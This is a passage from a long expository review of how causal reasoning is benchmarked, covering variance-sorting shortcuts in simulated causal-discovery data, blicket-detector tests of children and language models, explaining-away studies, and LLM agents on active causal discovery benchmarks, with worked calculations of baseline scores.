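When the models wrote and used a summary after every trial, all four scored higher, and all but o4-mini improved significantly during the episode. Telling them the general principles raised scores even more. The models could in theory have worked these out from their own results, so they may, like VMPO, have struggled to use evidence they already had. But a model with a good summary may also choose better experiments. Calculating how much uncertainty remained after each model's dips, as Wang and colleagues did for VMPO, would help separate the two explanations.

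A model with a good average score could still blunder. Claude 3.7 was among the stronger models once it had the principles, but in 20–25% of those trials it put at least one stone with a negative value into the cauldron, which the random heuristic never does.

In the last experiment, the chemistry changed without warning after ten trials. The models had their summaries and knew about the pairs and the range of values. With this help, Gemini 2.5's and Claude 3.7's scores dropped at first and then recovered fully. Without it, both models' scores collapsed after the change. GPT-4o played well before the change, but afterwards its scores were indistinguishable from the heuristic's. The heuristic is a demanding baseline here because it has no memory and so has nothing to unlearn, while a player that relies on an outdated table could do worse than one that dips at random.

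## Causal graphs recovered by sorting variables by variance

The random heuristic in Alchemy was too weak to explain the later agents' scores, but a simple rule for recovering causal graphs from data matched two leading programs. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) tested the rule, which sorts the variables by variance and then runs a standard regression. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is the kind of graph used here.) Rescaling the data so that every variable had the same variance made several programs perform far worse.

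These programs take a table of observations and return a graph, without acting or experimenting. Researchers rarely know the true graph of a real system, so they mostly test the programs on simulated data, and the shortcut came from the simulation.

### Variance grows along the arrows

A typical simulation draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random weight, and sets each variable to the weighted sum of its causes plus some noise. If A is the only cause of B, and the arrow has weight w, then

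B = wA + noise  
Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(noise)

B's variance is A's variance multiplied by w², plus the variance of B's own noise. B therefore always varies more than A if w is above 1 or below −1. It often does when the link is weaker too, because the noise adds enough variance to make up the difference.

Reisach and colleagues followed common practice and drew weights between 0.5 and 2 in size, with either sign. The standard deviation of the noise was in the same range. Two thirds of these weights are larger than 1 in size, and if A has no causes of its own, B has a higher variance than A with a probability above 0.93. The squared weight and the variance of the noise both average 1.75, so the average variance grows along a chain, from 1.75 for the first variable to 4.8 for the second and 10.2 for the third.

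Varsortability is the share of directed paths in a causal graph that run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Ties count as half, and several paths of the same length between the same two variables count once. When varsortability is 1, sorting by increasing variance gives a correct causal order. At 0.5, sorting is no better than chance, and at 0 it gives the reverse of a correct order.

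Take a chain A → B → C → D with weights 2, 0.5 and 2, where each variable's noise has a variance of 1:

Var(A) = 1  
Var(B) = 2² × 1 + 1 = 5  
Var(C) = 0.5² × 5 + 1 = 2.25  
Var(D) = 2² × 2.25 + 1 = 10

The chain contains six directed paths: three single arrows, two paths of two arrows, and the whole chain. Only B → C runs from higher to lower variance, so varsortability is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The rule, which Reisach and colleagues named sortnregress, has two steps:

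1. Sort the variables from lowest to highest variance.
2. Regress each variable on all those before it, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, and draw an arrow for every coefficient that is left.

In the example, the order is A, C, B, D. With enough data, the regression for C gives a link from A, although A affects C only through B. The regression for B gives links from A and C, and the regression for D gives a link from C alone. The rule therefore gets A → B and C → D right, reverses B → C, and adds a false arrow from A to C. If varsortability were 1, the rule would recover the whole graph.

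### Level with NOTEARS and GOLEM

NOTEARS (2018) and GOLEM (2020) adjust all the possible link weights together in small steps to fit the data while avoiding loops. Their success on data with normally distributed noise of a different variance for each variable was surprising, because several graphs can usually explain such data equally well. Peters and Bühlmann's proof that observations determine the graph requires equal noise variances, so it doesn't cover this case.

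Reisach and colleagues simulated graphs with 10, 30 and 50 variables and drew 1,000 observations from each. They repeated every combination of graph type, size and noise ten times. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in every setting. They scored each program by the number of wrong arrows in its graph and by the number of pairs of variables for which the graph would wrongly predict the effect of intervening on one variable on the other. On the raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM.

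Next, they subtracted each variable's mean and divided by its standard deviation. This doesn't change the causal graph or the correlations, but it makes every variance 1 and varsortability exactly 0.5, so sortnregress became a regression in random order. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances went from excellent results to far worse ones. Both also failed at the easier task of finding the set of graphs that fit the observations equally well, so the limits of observational data don't explain the drop.

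Another version of GOLEM, which allows unequal noise variances, improved after rescaling. This fits the researchers' analysis of how the programs start their search. On raw data, this version's first adjustments favour arrows into low-variance variables, which is usually the wrong direction in these simulations. The researchers only conjecture that these first steps are important.

### Centimetres and millimetres

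NOTEARS looks for the graph that leaves the smallest total squared error, and a two-variable example shows why this favours arrows towards higher variance. Suppose that A and B are lengths in centimetres, A has a variance of 1, and B is A plus noise with a variance of 1. If the graph is A → B, nothing explains A, so its whole variance counts as error, along with whatever part of B remains unexplained by A:

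A → B: Var(A) + Var(B given A) = 1 + 1 = 2  
B → A: Var(B) + Var(A given B) = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5

The correct graph leaves less error. Now somebody records A in millimetres and keeps B in centimetres. The values of A become ten times as large and its variance a hundred times as large:

A → B: 100 + 1 = 101  
B → A: 2 + 50 = 52

With the new unit, the wrong graph leaves less error, and sortnregress also reverses the arrow because A now has the higher variance. But A still causes B and B still has no effect on A, so someone who knew the causal direction would give the same answer in either unit.

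Measuring every variable in the same unit wouldn't solve the problem. In Reisach and colleagues' example, a dart player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both are distances, but the cause may well vary more than the effect.

### What rescaling adds to the baseline

Sortnregress matched the programs' scores, which showed that the shortcut was enough to reach those scores, but not that the programs used it. Rescaling the variables tested whether the programs depended on the shortcut.

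Rescaling alone would have been weaker evidence that the methods rely on variance, because it can also disrupt a sound method. For example, NOTEARS and GOLEM discard links with weights below 0.3, and rescaling changes the weights. Reisach and colleagues found the same pattern across a wide range of thresholds, but a critic could still suspect that some other setting was responsible. That is harder to argue when a rule that orders the variables only by variance does equally well on the raw data.

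| | Program does much worse after rescaling | Program does as well after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by variance matches the program on raw data | The program very probably relied on variance | The test is too easy, but the program has another way to pass it |
| Sorting by variance does much worse on raw data | The program uses the scale in some other way, or rescaling disrupted it | No sign of this shortcut |

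NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM belong in the top left cell.

Reisach and colleagues also ran the programs on real measurements of protein signalling. The dataset has 853 observations of 11 variables, and experts broadly accept a graph of 17 arrows for it. Average varsortability was 0.57. In a separate simulation, sortnregress had done no better than a random order when varsortability was between 0.33 and 0.66, so the variances in this dataset offered little to exploit. No program was clearly best, and most did about as well as a regression in random order or a graph with no arrows. Rescaling the data had only small and inconsistent effects. The programs' success in simulation didn't carry over to this dataset, though one dataset can't establish what is typical of real systems.

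### Patterns that survive rescaling

Equal variances don't remove every trace of how the simulation works. Take a chain of three variables in which each weight and each noise variance is 1. The variances are 1, 2 and 3, so noise makes up half of the second variable's variance but only a third of the third's. The correlation between neighbours therefore rises along the chain:

first and second: √(1/2) ≈ 0.71  
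second and third: √(2/3) ≈ 0.82

Rescaling doesn't change correlations, so a player can guess that the arrows point in the direction in which the correlations increase. Reisach and colleagues found that this guess was right for 73% of rescaled three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains, with weights from the usual range. If the noise is normally distributed, a reversed chain with suitable weights could have produced exactly the same observations. The guess works because the simulation draws the weights and noise the same way at every step. When the weights were between 0.1 and 0.9 in absolute value, accuracy on three-variable chains was only 56%.

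Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, turned this pattern into a rule for whole graphs. They sorted variables by R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the others explains. R² doesn't depend on units, and in simulated data it tends to rise along the arrows. It is an imperfect guide to causal order because the regression uses a variable's effects as well as its causes. In the three-variable chain, R² is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.67, so sorting by R² puts the last two variables in the wrong order.

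In 1,000 simulated systems of 20 rescaled variables, sorting by variance did no better than a random order. Sorting by R² beat the established program PC and matched or beat another, FGES, when the order of R² values closely matched the direction of the causal arrows. In graphs where a few variables have most of the links, R² sorting beat both programs in all but the least favourable cases.

The results differed for the protein data, where 82% of paths ran from lower to higher R², but a graph from the R² rule wrongly predicted the effects of interventions for 48.1 pairs of variables on average. A random order averaged 52.6 wrong pairs, a graph without arrows had 53, and PC did best with 43.7. The same paper reports a varsortability of 0.65 for these data, which is higher than the 2021 figure but still within the range where sorting by variance had done no better than chance.

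Other researchers have tried to generate cleaner data. One method, iSCM, standardises each variable before using it to compute its effects, so that variance can't build up along the arrows. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compared iSCM with two other new methods and with ordinary rescaling. Sorting by variance performed near chance on data from all four, but sorting by R² still recovered much of the causal order in the iSCM data.

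Another pattern persisted under all four methods because it comes from the random graphs themselves. A variable's relatives are the variable itself, its direct and indirect causes, and everything that any of these affect. In the graph A → C ← B, C has three relatives, while A and B have two each. An arrow never leads to a variable with fewer relatives, because every relative of a cause is also a relative of its effect. A program can estimate how many relatives a variable has by counting the variables that correlate with it. In random graphs with one or two links per variable, a common choice in published tests, sorting by this count performed nearly as well as the leading program FLOP on several kinds of data.

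Counting relatives is a sounder method than comparing variances because it doesn't depend on units and the rule about inheriting relatives holds in every causal graph. Reisach and colleagues also proved that if the count rises along every arrow, no other graph implies the same pattern of dependence among the variables. The usual random graphs make this easy case too common. In real-world graphs, the share of arrows that the count ordered correctly ranged from 0.5 (chance level), for the protein graph, to 0.96. Reisach and colleagues suggest instead building test graphs that repeat the same variables at successive times. If every influence in the system eventually leads back to the variable where it started, the counts become nearly equal as the number of time steps grows.

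The choice of test graphs can decide which program does better. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) compared FLOP with DirectLiNGAM, a program that uses the shape of the noise to find the direction of arrows. FLOP had fewer errors on random graphs with 50 variables, although the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. On chains, FLOP found the links but had to guess their direction, and DirectLiNGAM did better. Densely linked graphs create another shortcut, because a guess that two variables are linked is often right. Kugler and colleagues argue that test designers should state such choices as openly as theorists state their assumptions. On that view, a researcher could legitimately sort by variance but would have to defend the assumption that variance rises along the arrows in the system being studied.

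### The sorting rule in later tests

Some later papers include the sorting rules from the start. *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) uses sorting by variance to expose artefacts in its simulated data. On linear systems with 100 variables and 400 links, the rule's average precision was 0.80 out of 1, while two deep-learning programs scored 0.12 and 0.05. Two versions of the paper's own program, SEA, scored 0.84 and 0.91. SEA also beat the rule in every other setting, so it must do more than sort by variance. But it was trained on simulated graphs of the same general kind, so it may have learned the R² pattern or the count of relatives.

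*Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) reports both variance and R² sorting as baselines. Its method beat sorting by variance in three of four settings with 500 variables. The paper also reports low sortability on real-world graphs and concludes that they are much harder. That may not follow, because the hardest sortability score is 0.5, and a score near 0 would mean that sorting in the opposite direction works.

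In November 2026, Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, described a toolkit for testing programs on time series. Reviewers' questions had led them to check it for the variance shortcut. They used nine graphs with four to eight variables and ran each ten times. Varsortability averaged 0.93 for links within a single time step. They compared DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series, with sortnregress and with the same regression in random order. The scores are for directed F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many proposed arrows are right with how many true arrows the program found:

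| Method | Raw data | Rescaled data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sortnregress | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Regression in random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Rescaling the data reduces DYNOTEARS's lead over the random-order regression, which serves as a control, from 0.20 to 0.03. It therefore removes most of the method's apparent ability to order variables within a time step. The regression already scores 0.79 because causes come before their effects, so the direction of any link from an earlier time step is known. Ferdous and Gani conclude that performance on rescaled data "remains well above chance", which is true if chance means guessing which links exist.

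Retuning DYNOTEARS for the rescaled data raised its score by less than 0.01, so unsuitable settings probably don't explain the drop. The programs that ignore units scored exactly the same before and after rescaling. The shortcut could affect only one to three links in each graph, which limited the drop here, but on data with seasonal swings the score fell from 0.79 to 0.46. The toolkit now records varsortability for every dataset it generates, offers rescaled versions, and runs both regressions by default.

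## Language models and the blicket detector

Reisach and colleagues exposed the variance shortcut by changing the data so that variance no longer helped. A game that psychologists first built for children makes a similar check possible for agents that run experiments. A machine lights up when the player puts certain objects on it. These objects, called "blickets", look no different from the rest. On some machines any one blicket is enough (the disjunctive rule), while on others all the blickets have to be there together (the conjunctive rule). The player tries objects on the machine and then says which ones are blickets.

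Both rules have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each blicket to the light, and differ only in how the causes combine. A player can therefore understand interventions and still fail because it expects the causes to combine in the wrong way.

### A habit that works on one machine

Suppose that A and B are blickets and C is not. One player always assumes that a single blicket is enough, so it tests each object alone and names those that light the machine:

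| Objects on the machine | Any one is enough | All are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | On | Off |
| B | On | Off |
| C | Off | Off |
| Player's answer | A and B (right) | None (wrong) |
| A and B, which the player never tries | On | On |

This player gets every disjunctive machine right and every conjunctive machine wrong. A player that considers both rules also gets every disjunctive machine right, so a score on those machines alone cannot show whether a player inferred the rule or assumed it.

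The habit also affects which tests are worth running. Four objects allow 15 sets of blickets, leaving out the empty set, and each set can go with either rule, which makes 30 hypotheses. They divide as follows:

A alone: 9 hypotheses predict a light, 21 predict none  
A and B together: 15 predict a light, 15 predict none

Testing a pair of objects eliminates half of the 30 hypotheses whether or not the light comes on. Testing A alone eliminates more than half if the light comes on but only 9 if it stays off, and it always stays off on a machine that needs two blickets. Starting with single objects is therefore a good strategy mainly for a player that already expects the disjunctive rule.

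### Children and trained agents

Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, let 85 children aged four and five explore a virtual machine with three objects. Children who had first seen an example of each of the two rules tried about 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, whichever rule applied. Their choices did not match those of ideal observers that maximised information or reward. The children often repeated a combination or put the same objects on in a different order. This is wasteful if only the two rules are possible, as the ideal observers' designers assumed, but sensible for a child who suspects that order matters.

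In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), reinforcement learners with memory mastered the machines in their training but did poorly on held-out ones. They could soon tell the two rules apart but could not identify the blickets. The researchers suspect memorisation, although they note that the game may offer too few hypotheses to learn from. A much simpler learner, which stores a value for each action after each history and cannot generalise, reached the maximum reward on familiar machines after 70 episodes on average, so a perfect score on those machines is not evidence of causal reasoning.

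### Language models that expected one cause to be enough

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The agent could make up to 32 moves, each putting one object on the machine or taking one off. To succeed, it then had to classify every object correctly. The prompt mentioned a hidden rule but did not specify what kinds of rule were possible. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemma 3.

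The researchers compared the language models with two reference players. One moved and answered at random. The other, an ideal observer that the paper calls an oracle, chose the move expected to give the most information. It solved every game, and with eight objects it needed about 12.7 moves under the conjunctive rule and 14.6 under the disjunctive rule, so the conjunctive rule is no harder for a player that explores well. The language models did systematically worse under the conjunctive rule, and worst when that rule was combined with eight objects.

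This comparison lacks a baseline player that tests one object at a time. With eight objects, that player would need only 15 moves and would score 100% under the disjunctive rule. A player that answers by coin flip gets all eight objects right in one game out of 256 on average, so beating it under that rule is very weak evidence of causal reasoning. The researchers also tested the conjunctive rule, and those games show whether an agent is only testing objects one at a time, even without the missing baseline.

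They also measured how many of the 512 hypotheses each player's moves had left open by the end of an eight-object game. The averages below are converted from the paper's progress scores:

| Player | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 65 |
| Random moves | 30 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 104 |

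Random moves also leave more hypotheses open under the conjunctive rule, so part of the models' gap comes from the game itself. GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted for this with a scale on which the random player scores 0 and a perfect explorer scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.98 under the disjunctive rule and 0.38 under the conjunctive one. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.58 and 0.47, a small difference given how much its games varied. The evidence for biased exploration is much stronger for GPT-4o than for the others. However, the random player had an advantage because it always used all 32 moves, while GPT-4o stopped after about 19.

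Poor exploration accounted for only part of the models' errors. When the models received the ideal observer's record of tests, which rules out all but one hypothesis, they all did better under the conjunctive rule. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, although its own exploration had been no better than random. GPT-4o still did worse under the conjunctive rule than under the disjunctive one.

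GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models start with a strong prior expectation of the disjunctive rule. Such an expectation can act as a shortcut, because it often gives the right answer without the test that would settle the matter. It would explain why an agent skips that test, but not why it fails with a complete record. If *p* is the prior probability of the one hypothesis that fits the record, its probability afterwards is

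*p* × 1 / (*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0) = 1

for any *p* above zero. A model that still answers wrongly must have misread or ignored some of the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o wrote that a certain object had lit the machine by itself, which had never happened, and concluded that the other blicket was not one.

### Adults who watch and adults who experiment

The same paper compares the models with people on a test that has two possible answers. After seeing how a machine works with other objects, the player learns that A and B each fail alone and that A and C together turn on the light, but never sees C tried alone. If one blicket is enough, only C is a blicket, but if all are needed (the conjunctive rule), A is one too. When the earlier evidence supported the conjunctive rule, four-year-olds tended to call A a blicket, while adults and most of the models tended not to. GX-Chen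 and colleagues speculate that models learned the adult bias from human text, but they caution that similar answers don't imply similar mechanisms.

The adults in that comparison could only watch. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested 306 adults on a machine with four objects, two of which worked. A third of the adults chose their own tests, a third watched the tests of a partner from the first group, and a third proposed tests but saw the results of a partner's tests instead. Under the conjunctive rule, 69% of the first group identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the second, who saw the same evidence, and only 12% of the third. Adults are evidently better at finding conjunctive rules than experiments in which they only watched had suggested.

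The researchers then let six language models experiment in the same way. To succeed, a player had to identify both the objects and the rule:

| Player | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who experimented | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
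| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek, chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

DeepSeek's reasoning model looks as good as GPT-5 on the disjunctive rule alone, but the conjunctive rule separates them completely. GPT-5 failed only twice, which is too few to show a bias, because both failures would fall under the same rule about half the time by chance. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally score below the top human performers on conjunctive rules, but they chose those performers for having perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten them.

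The adults ran an average of 9.6 tests under the conjunctive rule and 6.4 under the disjunctive rule. This weakens another piece of evidence in the 2025 paper, which treats the models' shorter exploration under the disjunctive rule as a sign of bias. When one object alone lights the machine, the player learns a lot at once and can reasonably stop sooner.

### Putting both rules on the list

GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by making the model write out between 16 and 96 different hypotheses as short computer programs. The computer ran each program on the results so far and discarded those that failed to reproduce them. The model then received the remaining hypotheses and picked a move that could eliminate more. With enough hypotheses, the agent did as well under the conjunctive rule as under the disjunctive one.

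The prompt for this method also included an instruction to consider only rules that require one or all of the blickets. The ordinary agent's prompt lacked this instruction, and the paper doesn't report how that agent would have performed with it. The sampling may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) described both rules to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the start. With no other help, it solved every standard game of either kind. The description may not be the only reason, because Sonnet 4.5 is also newer than the models in the 2025 paper. So the disjunctive bias is large in several models, hardly visible in GPT-5, and absent in Sonnet 4.5 when the prompt names both rules. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the bias may have shrunk further since.

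### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

Even a player that has listed the right hypotheses may test only its favourite. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was "increasing numbers". People who mostly proposed triples that fitted their own, narrower guess were less likely to find the rule on their first attempt.

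In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar puzzles to eleven language models and found the same tendency. Prompts adapted from human studies raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. One of them, Think-in-Opposites, is an instruction to choose a test that is the opposite of the previous one in some respect. On a blicket game that included a third kind of rule, this prompt raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86% with reasoning switched on, but lowered it from 64% to 56% with reasoning switched off. The researchers pooled these figures over all three kinds of rule, so they don't show whether the prompt helped with conjunctive rules.

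Models that had practised Think-in-Opposites on number puzzles also improved on the blicket game without the prompt, though the prompt itself helped more. This suggests they had learned something about testing that was not specific to numbers.

The measure of confirmation bias is harder to interpret. It divides the number of tests that should fail under the player's guess by the number that should succeed, and a low ratio counts as bias. If a player guesses that either A or B is enough to light the machine, testing A alone counts as confirming, because the guess predicts a light. But if the machine needs both, that test proves the guess wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can refute a guess when the true rule is narrower, and defend the measure on the grounds that their target rules are generally broad. That defence doesn't apply to the blicket game, where the conjunctive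 rule is always narrower than the disjunctive rule for the same two objects.

### A rule that changes midway

Since Sonnet 4.5 solved the standard games, Alderete and colleagues made the rule change without warning. At first, A and B together lit the machine. After the agent had lit it a set number of times, it needed C, D and E instead. The researchers compared the plain model with one that followed a four-stage plan for exploring, and with one that also had a monitor, a smaller model that could announce that the rule seemed to have changed. Each version played 50 games:

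| | Plain model | With plan | With plan and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the change (always right) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered just after the change, with no new evidence (always wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Saw new evidence and answered correctly | 22 of 30 | 31 of 33 | 41 of 43 |
| Correct in all games | 70% | 68% | 90% |

When agents saw new evidence after the change, those with the plan were right 94% of the time, against 73% for the plain model. The overall scores do not show this advantage, but they also count agents that answered just after the change, before seeing any evidence of it, when even an ideal observer would be wrong. The comparison is not entirely fair, because each agent decides when to stop, so the versions may have seen new evidence in different kinds of game.

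In all eight of its errors after new evidence, the plain model named all five objects. A model that expected only one cause would tend to name too few, so these errors have some other source. The plain model adapted to the change 22 times without a monitor, so the monitor's alert, which Alderete and colleagues describe as necessary for adapting, can be necessary only for the version that has one. The plan and monitor gave no reliable benefit when the correct objects worked only 70% of the time, or when the order of the objects mattered.

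### Two causes of one effect

Everyday causal judgments rarely have a fixed rule that gives a definite answer, as the blicket game does. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with 48 students on stories in which two independent causes, C₁ and C₂, can each produce an effect E. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion both raise social mobility. The models and students rated how likely one variable was, given what they knew about the others. The stories do not say how common or strong the causes are, so no single rating is correct.

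Researchers can still ask whether one causal model, with its strengths adjusted to the player, accounts for all the ratings. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, used this formula:

P(E | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Each C is 1 if its cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something else produces the effect. If b is 0 and both strengths are 1, this is the disjunctive rule.

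A worked example shows which questions are informative. Suppose each cause is present half the time. The table gives the probability of C₁ for two choices of strengths:

| What the player knows | b = 0, m = 1 | b = 0.2, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| C₂ is present | 50% | 50% |
| C₂ is absent | 50% | 50% |
| E occurred and C₂ is present | 50% | 57% |
| E occurred and C₂ is absent | 100% | 75% |

The difference between the last two rows is called explaining away. Once the effect has occurred, finding one cause makes the other less necessary to explain it. People show less explaining away than researchers usually expect, but the right-hand column shows that a weak effect can also come from sound reasoning about weak causes. The first two rows are a better test because no choice of causal strengths makes them differ. A player who reasons by association expects related things to occur together, and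 so will rate C₁ higher when C₂ is present.

Most of the more than 20 language models in the 2026 paper avoided that mistake, which people tend to make, and most explained away more strongly than people did. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) likewise found explaining away in 27 of 30 cases. Irrelevant text in the prompt made associative errors more common, but reasoning step by step made many models more consistent. The models also gave less weight than people to causes that the story didn't mention. The prompt never ruled out such causes, so giving them more weight isn't necessarily a mistake.

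### What fitting adds, and a conclusion that reversed

Fitting allows a fair comparison when players may reasonably assume different causal strengths, because a single fixed rule would count a player who thinks the causes are weak as irrational. Dettki and colleagues also fitted the formula to ten of the eleven judgments and used it to predict the eleventh, which worked well for many models. But they didn't fit an associative alternative for comparison.

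In the 2025 work, the researchers fitted a rival model, the mutation sampler. It starts from a situation in which everything is present or everything is absent, changes one variable at a time, and calculates its judgment from the situations it has passed through. After a few steps, its judgment is still biased towards situations in which the causes occur together, so it behaves associatively. With many steps, it approaches the correct answer. The number of steps is an extra parameter, which the researchers penalised when comparing the fits.

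In a preprint from February 2025, Dettki and colleagues found that the sampler fitted three of the four language models better than the causal model alone, and concluded that associative reasoning often influenced their answers. In the conference version, Dettki, Lake and colleagues reported that the sampler improved the fit only for GPT-3.5, and concluded that the other three lacked the associative bias. The results for people were the same in both versions, so the method had not changed much, but the language models' answers had. The preprint's example prompt contrasts high urbanisation with "low", while the conference version's contrasts it with "normal". Whatever caused the change, a fitted tendency may reflect the particular prompts more than the model.

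The sampler won the comparison only for GPT-3.5, and apparently not because GPT-3.5 reasoned by association. The sampler's best fit used about 38 steps, compared with fewer than four for people, and after that many steps its associative starting point should hardly matter. The fit also gave the causes a negative strength, as if they prevented the effect, although the stories state the opposite.

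## Language-model agents against random graphs and fixed rules

Two benchmarks from 2026 give language-model agents larger causal problems than the blicket game and score simple baselines on the same problems. In one, the agent must produce a whole causal graph, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than a baseline that draws its graph at random. In the other, the agent must design a drone that survives a dangerous mission, and on some missions a fixed design beats nearly every agent. Both results depend heavily on the choice of baselines and the scoring method.

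### A graph on a budget of interventions

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests agents on generated linear systems of four to seven variables, none of them hidden. An agent first gets 15 to 50 observations. It can then set variables one at a time, and each intervention gives it 10 to 25 new samples. Its budget is the smallest number of interventions that would determine every link direction that observation leaves open, plus at most two extra. The agent then submits a graph, in which it can leave links undirected.

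The main score is directed F1:

F1 = 2 × correct arrows / (arrows submitted + true arrows)

These are the averages over six levels of difficulty, with eight systems in each:

| Player | Observation only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graph | 23.6% | – |

The random player's only input is the number of variables. It puts the variables in a random order, picks a number of arrows between zero and the maximum, and draws that many from earlier variables to later ones.

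PC, the established program also used in the tests of sorting by variance, removes the link between two variables if they are statistically independent after controlling for some of the others. It directs a link only where the observations determine its direction. Deb and colleagues added a greedy rule so that PC could use interventions. The rule picks the variable with the most undirected links, sets it to 3 above its usual average, and checks whether each neighbour's average shifts by more than 0.5, as it should if the neighbour is an effect of that variable.

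With this rule, PC beat Sonnet by 11 points (P = 0.025) and tripled its own score, so the interventions held a lot of usable information. Neither language model gained much from them. Sonnet scored lower with interventions, although the drop could have been chance on the two levels where Deb and colleagues tested it. An agent that understood what an intervention reveals should improve when it can run some. Comparing each model's scores with and without interventions doesn't depend on how well a random graph does.

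### Why a random graph scores 23.6%

The graphs are dense. At the second-easiest level, for example, six of the ten possible links between five variables exist. An arrow guessed at random joins two linked variables with probability 0.6 and points the right way half the time, so it is correct with probability 0.3. In a sparse graph, most guesses would join variables that have no link.

Deb and colleagues fitted a formula to the random player's scores, where r is the share of possible links that exist:

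random F1 ≈ r / (1 + 2r)

At this level, r is 0.6, and the formula gives 0.6 / 2.2, or 27.3%. The random player actually scored 23.8%. Because the player's method is so simple, its expected score can also be worked out directly. If it draws m arrows, 0.3m of them are correct on average, and

F1 = 2 × 0.3m / (m + 6)

This is 0.15 for two arrows, 0.30 for six and 0.375 for ten. The average over every m from 0 to 10 is 24.1%, much closer to the measured score. The same calculation gives 20.5% for the levels with seven variables and nine links, where the random player scored 20.5% and 20.7%.

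The calculation also shows that a player ignoring the data should draw all ten arrows, because expected F1 rises with each one added. Linking every pair of variables in a random order would score 36.3% on average over the six levels, more than Sonnet scored with interventions and about what it scored without them. Deb and colleagues warn that scores near 23.6% are not reliable evidence of causal discovery. By this calculation, their warning should apply to every language-model score in the benchmark.

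### A different floor for every measure

A player that links everything does well on directed F1 because the measure punishes missing arrows as well as wrong ones. Deb and colleagues also report F1 for the links alone, ignoring their direction, and the number of errors in each graph. An error is a link that is missing, superfluous, reversed or left undirected. The last two rows of this table follow from the sizes of the true graphs:

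| Player | Directed F1 | F1 ignoring direction | Errors per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 42.7% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with interventions | 31.7% | 56.3% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with interventions | 22.9% | 58.8% | 9.3 |
| Random graph | 23.6% | 46.6% | 8.2 |
| Every pair linked, random order | 36.3% | 72.7% | 9.6 |
| No links at all | 0% | 0% | 6.8 |

Linking every pair of variables beats even PC at finding links but makes more errors than any other method. An empty graph scores zero on F1 but has fewer errors than either language model's graph. Deb and colleagues consider the error count more robust because aggressive guessing affects it less. That is true, but the error count also rewards a method for proposing no links.

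PC's directed F1 from observations alone was 13.6%, ten points below the random graph's, because PC rarely assigned directions to links. Observations can't distinguish a chain A → B → C from its reverse, so PC correctly leaves both links undirected, and directed F1 gives it no credit for them. Its precision, the share of submitted arrows that are correct, averaged 82.6%, so directed F1 alone is a misleading measure of its performance.

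That figure is probably too high. A random arrow is correct 29.1% of the time on average over the six levels, yet the random player's reported precision is 35.0%. The two numbers agree if the benchmark counts a graph with no arrows as 100% precise. PC probably submitted many such graphs. Sonnet's precision with interventions was also 35.0%, so its arrows were only a little more reliable than random ones. PC with interventions reached 66.9%.

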